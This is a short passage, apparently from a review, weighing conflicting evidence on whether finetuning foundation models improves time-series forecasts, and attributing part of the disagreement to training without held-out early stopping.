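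The evidence on forecasting is mixed. Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026) report in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* that finetuning consistently improved forecasts over zero-shot use. Karaouli and colleagues found that finetuned models were not consistently much better than small models built for the task, which are a harder baseline than the same model before finetuning.

The finetuning procedure may explain part of the disagreement. Jerome and Simon trained for at least 50 steps however short the series was, and they did not use held-out data to decide when to stop, so early stopping might have prevented much of the damage.
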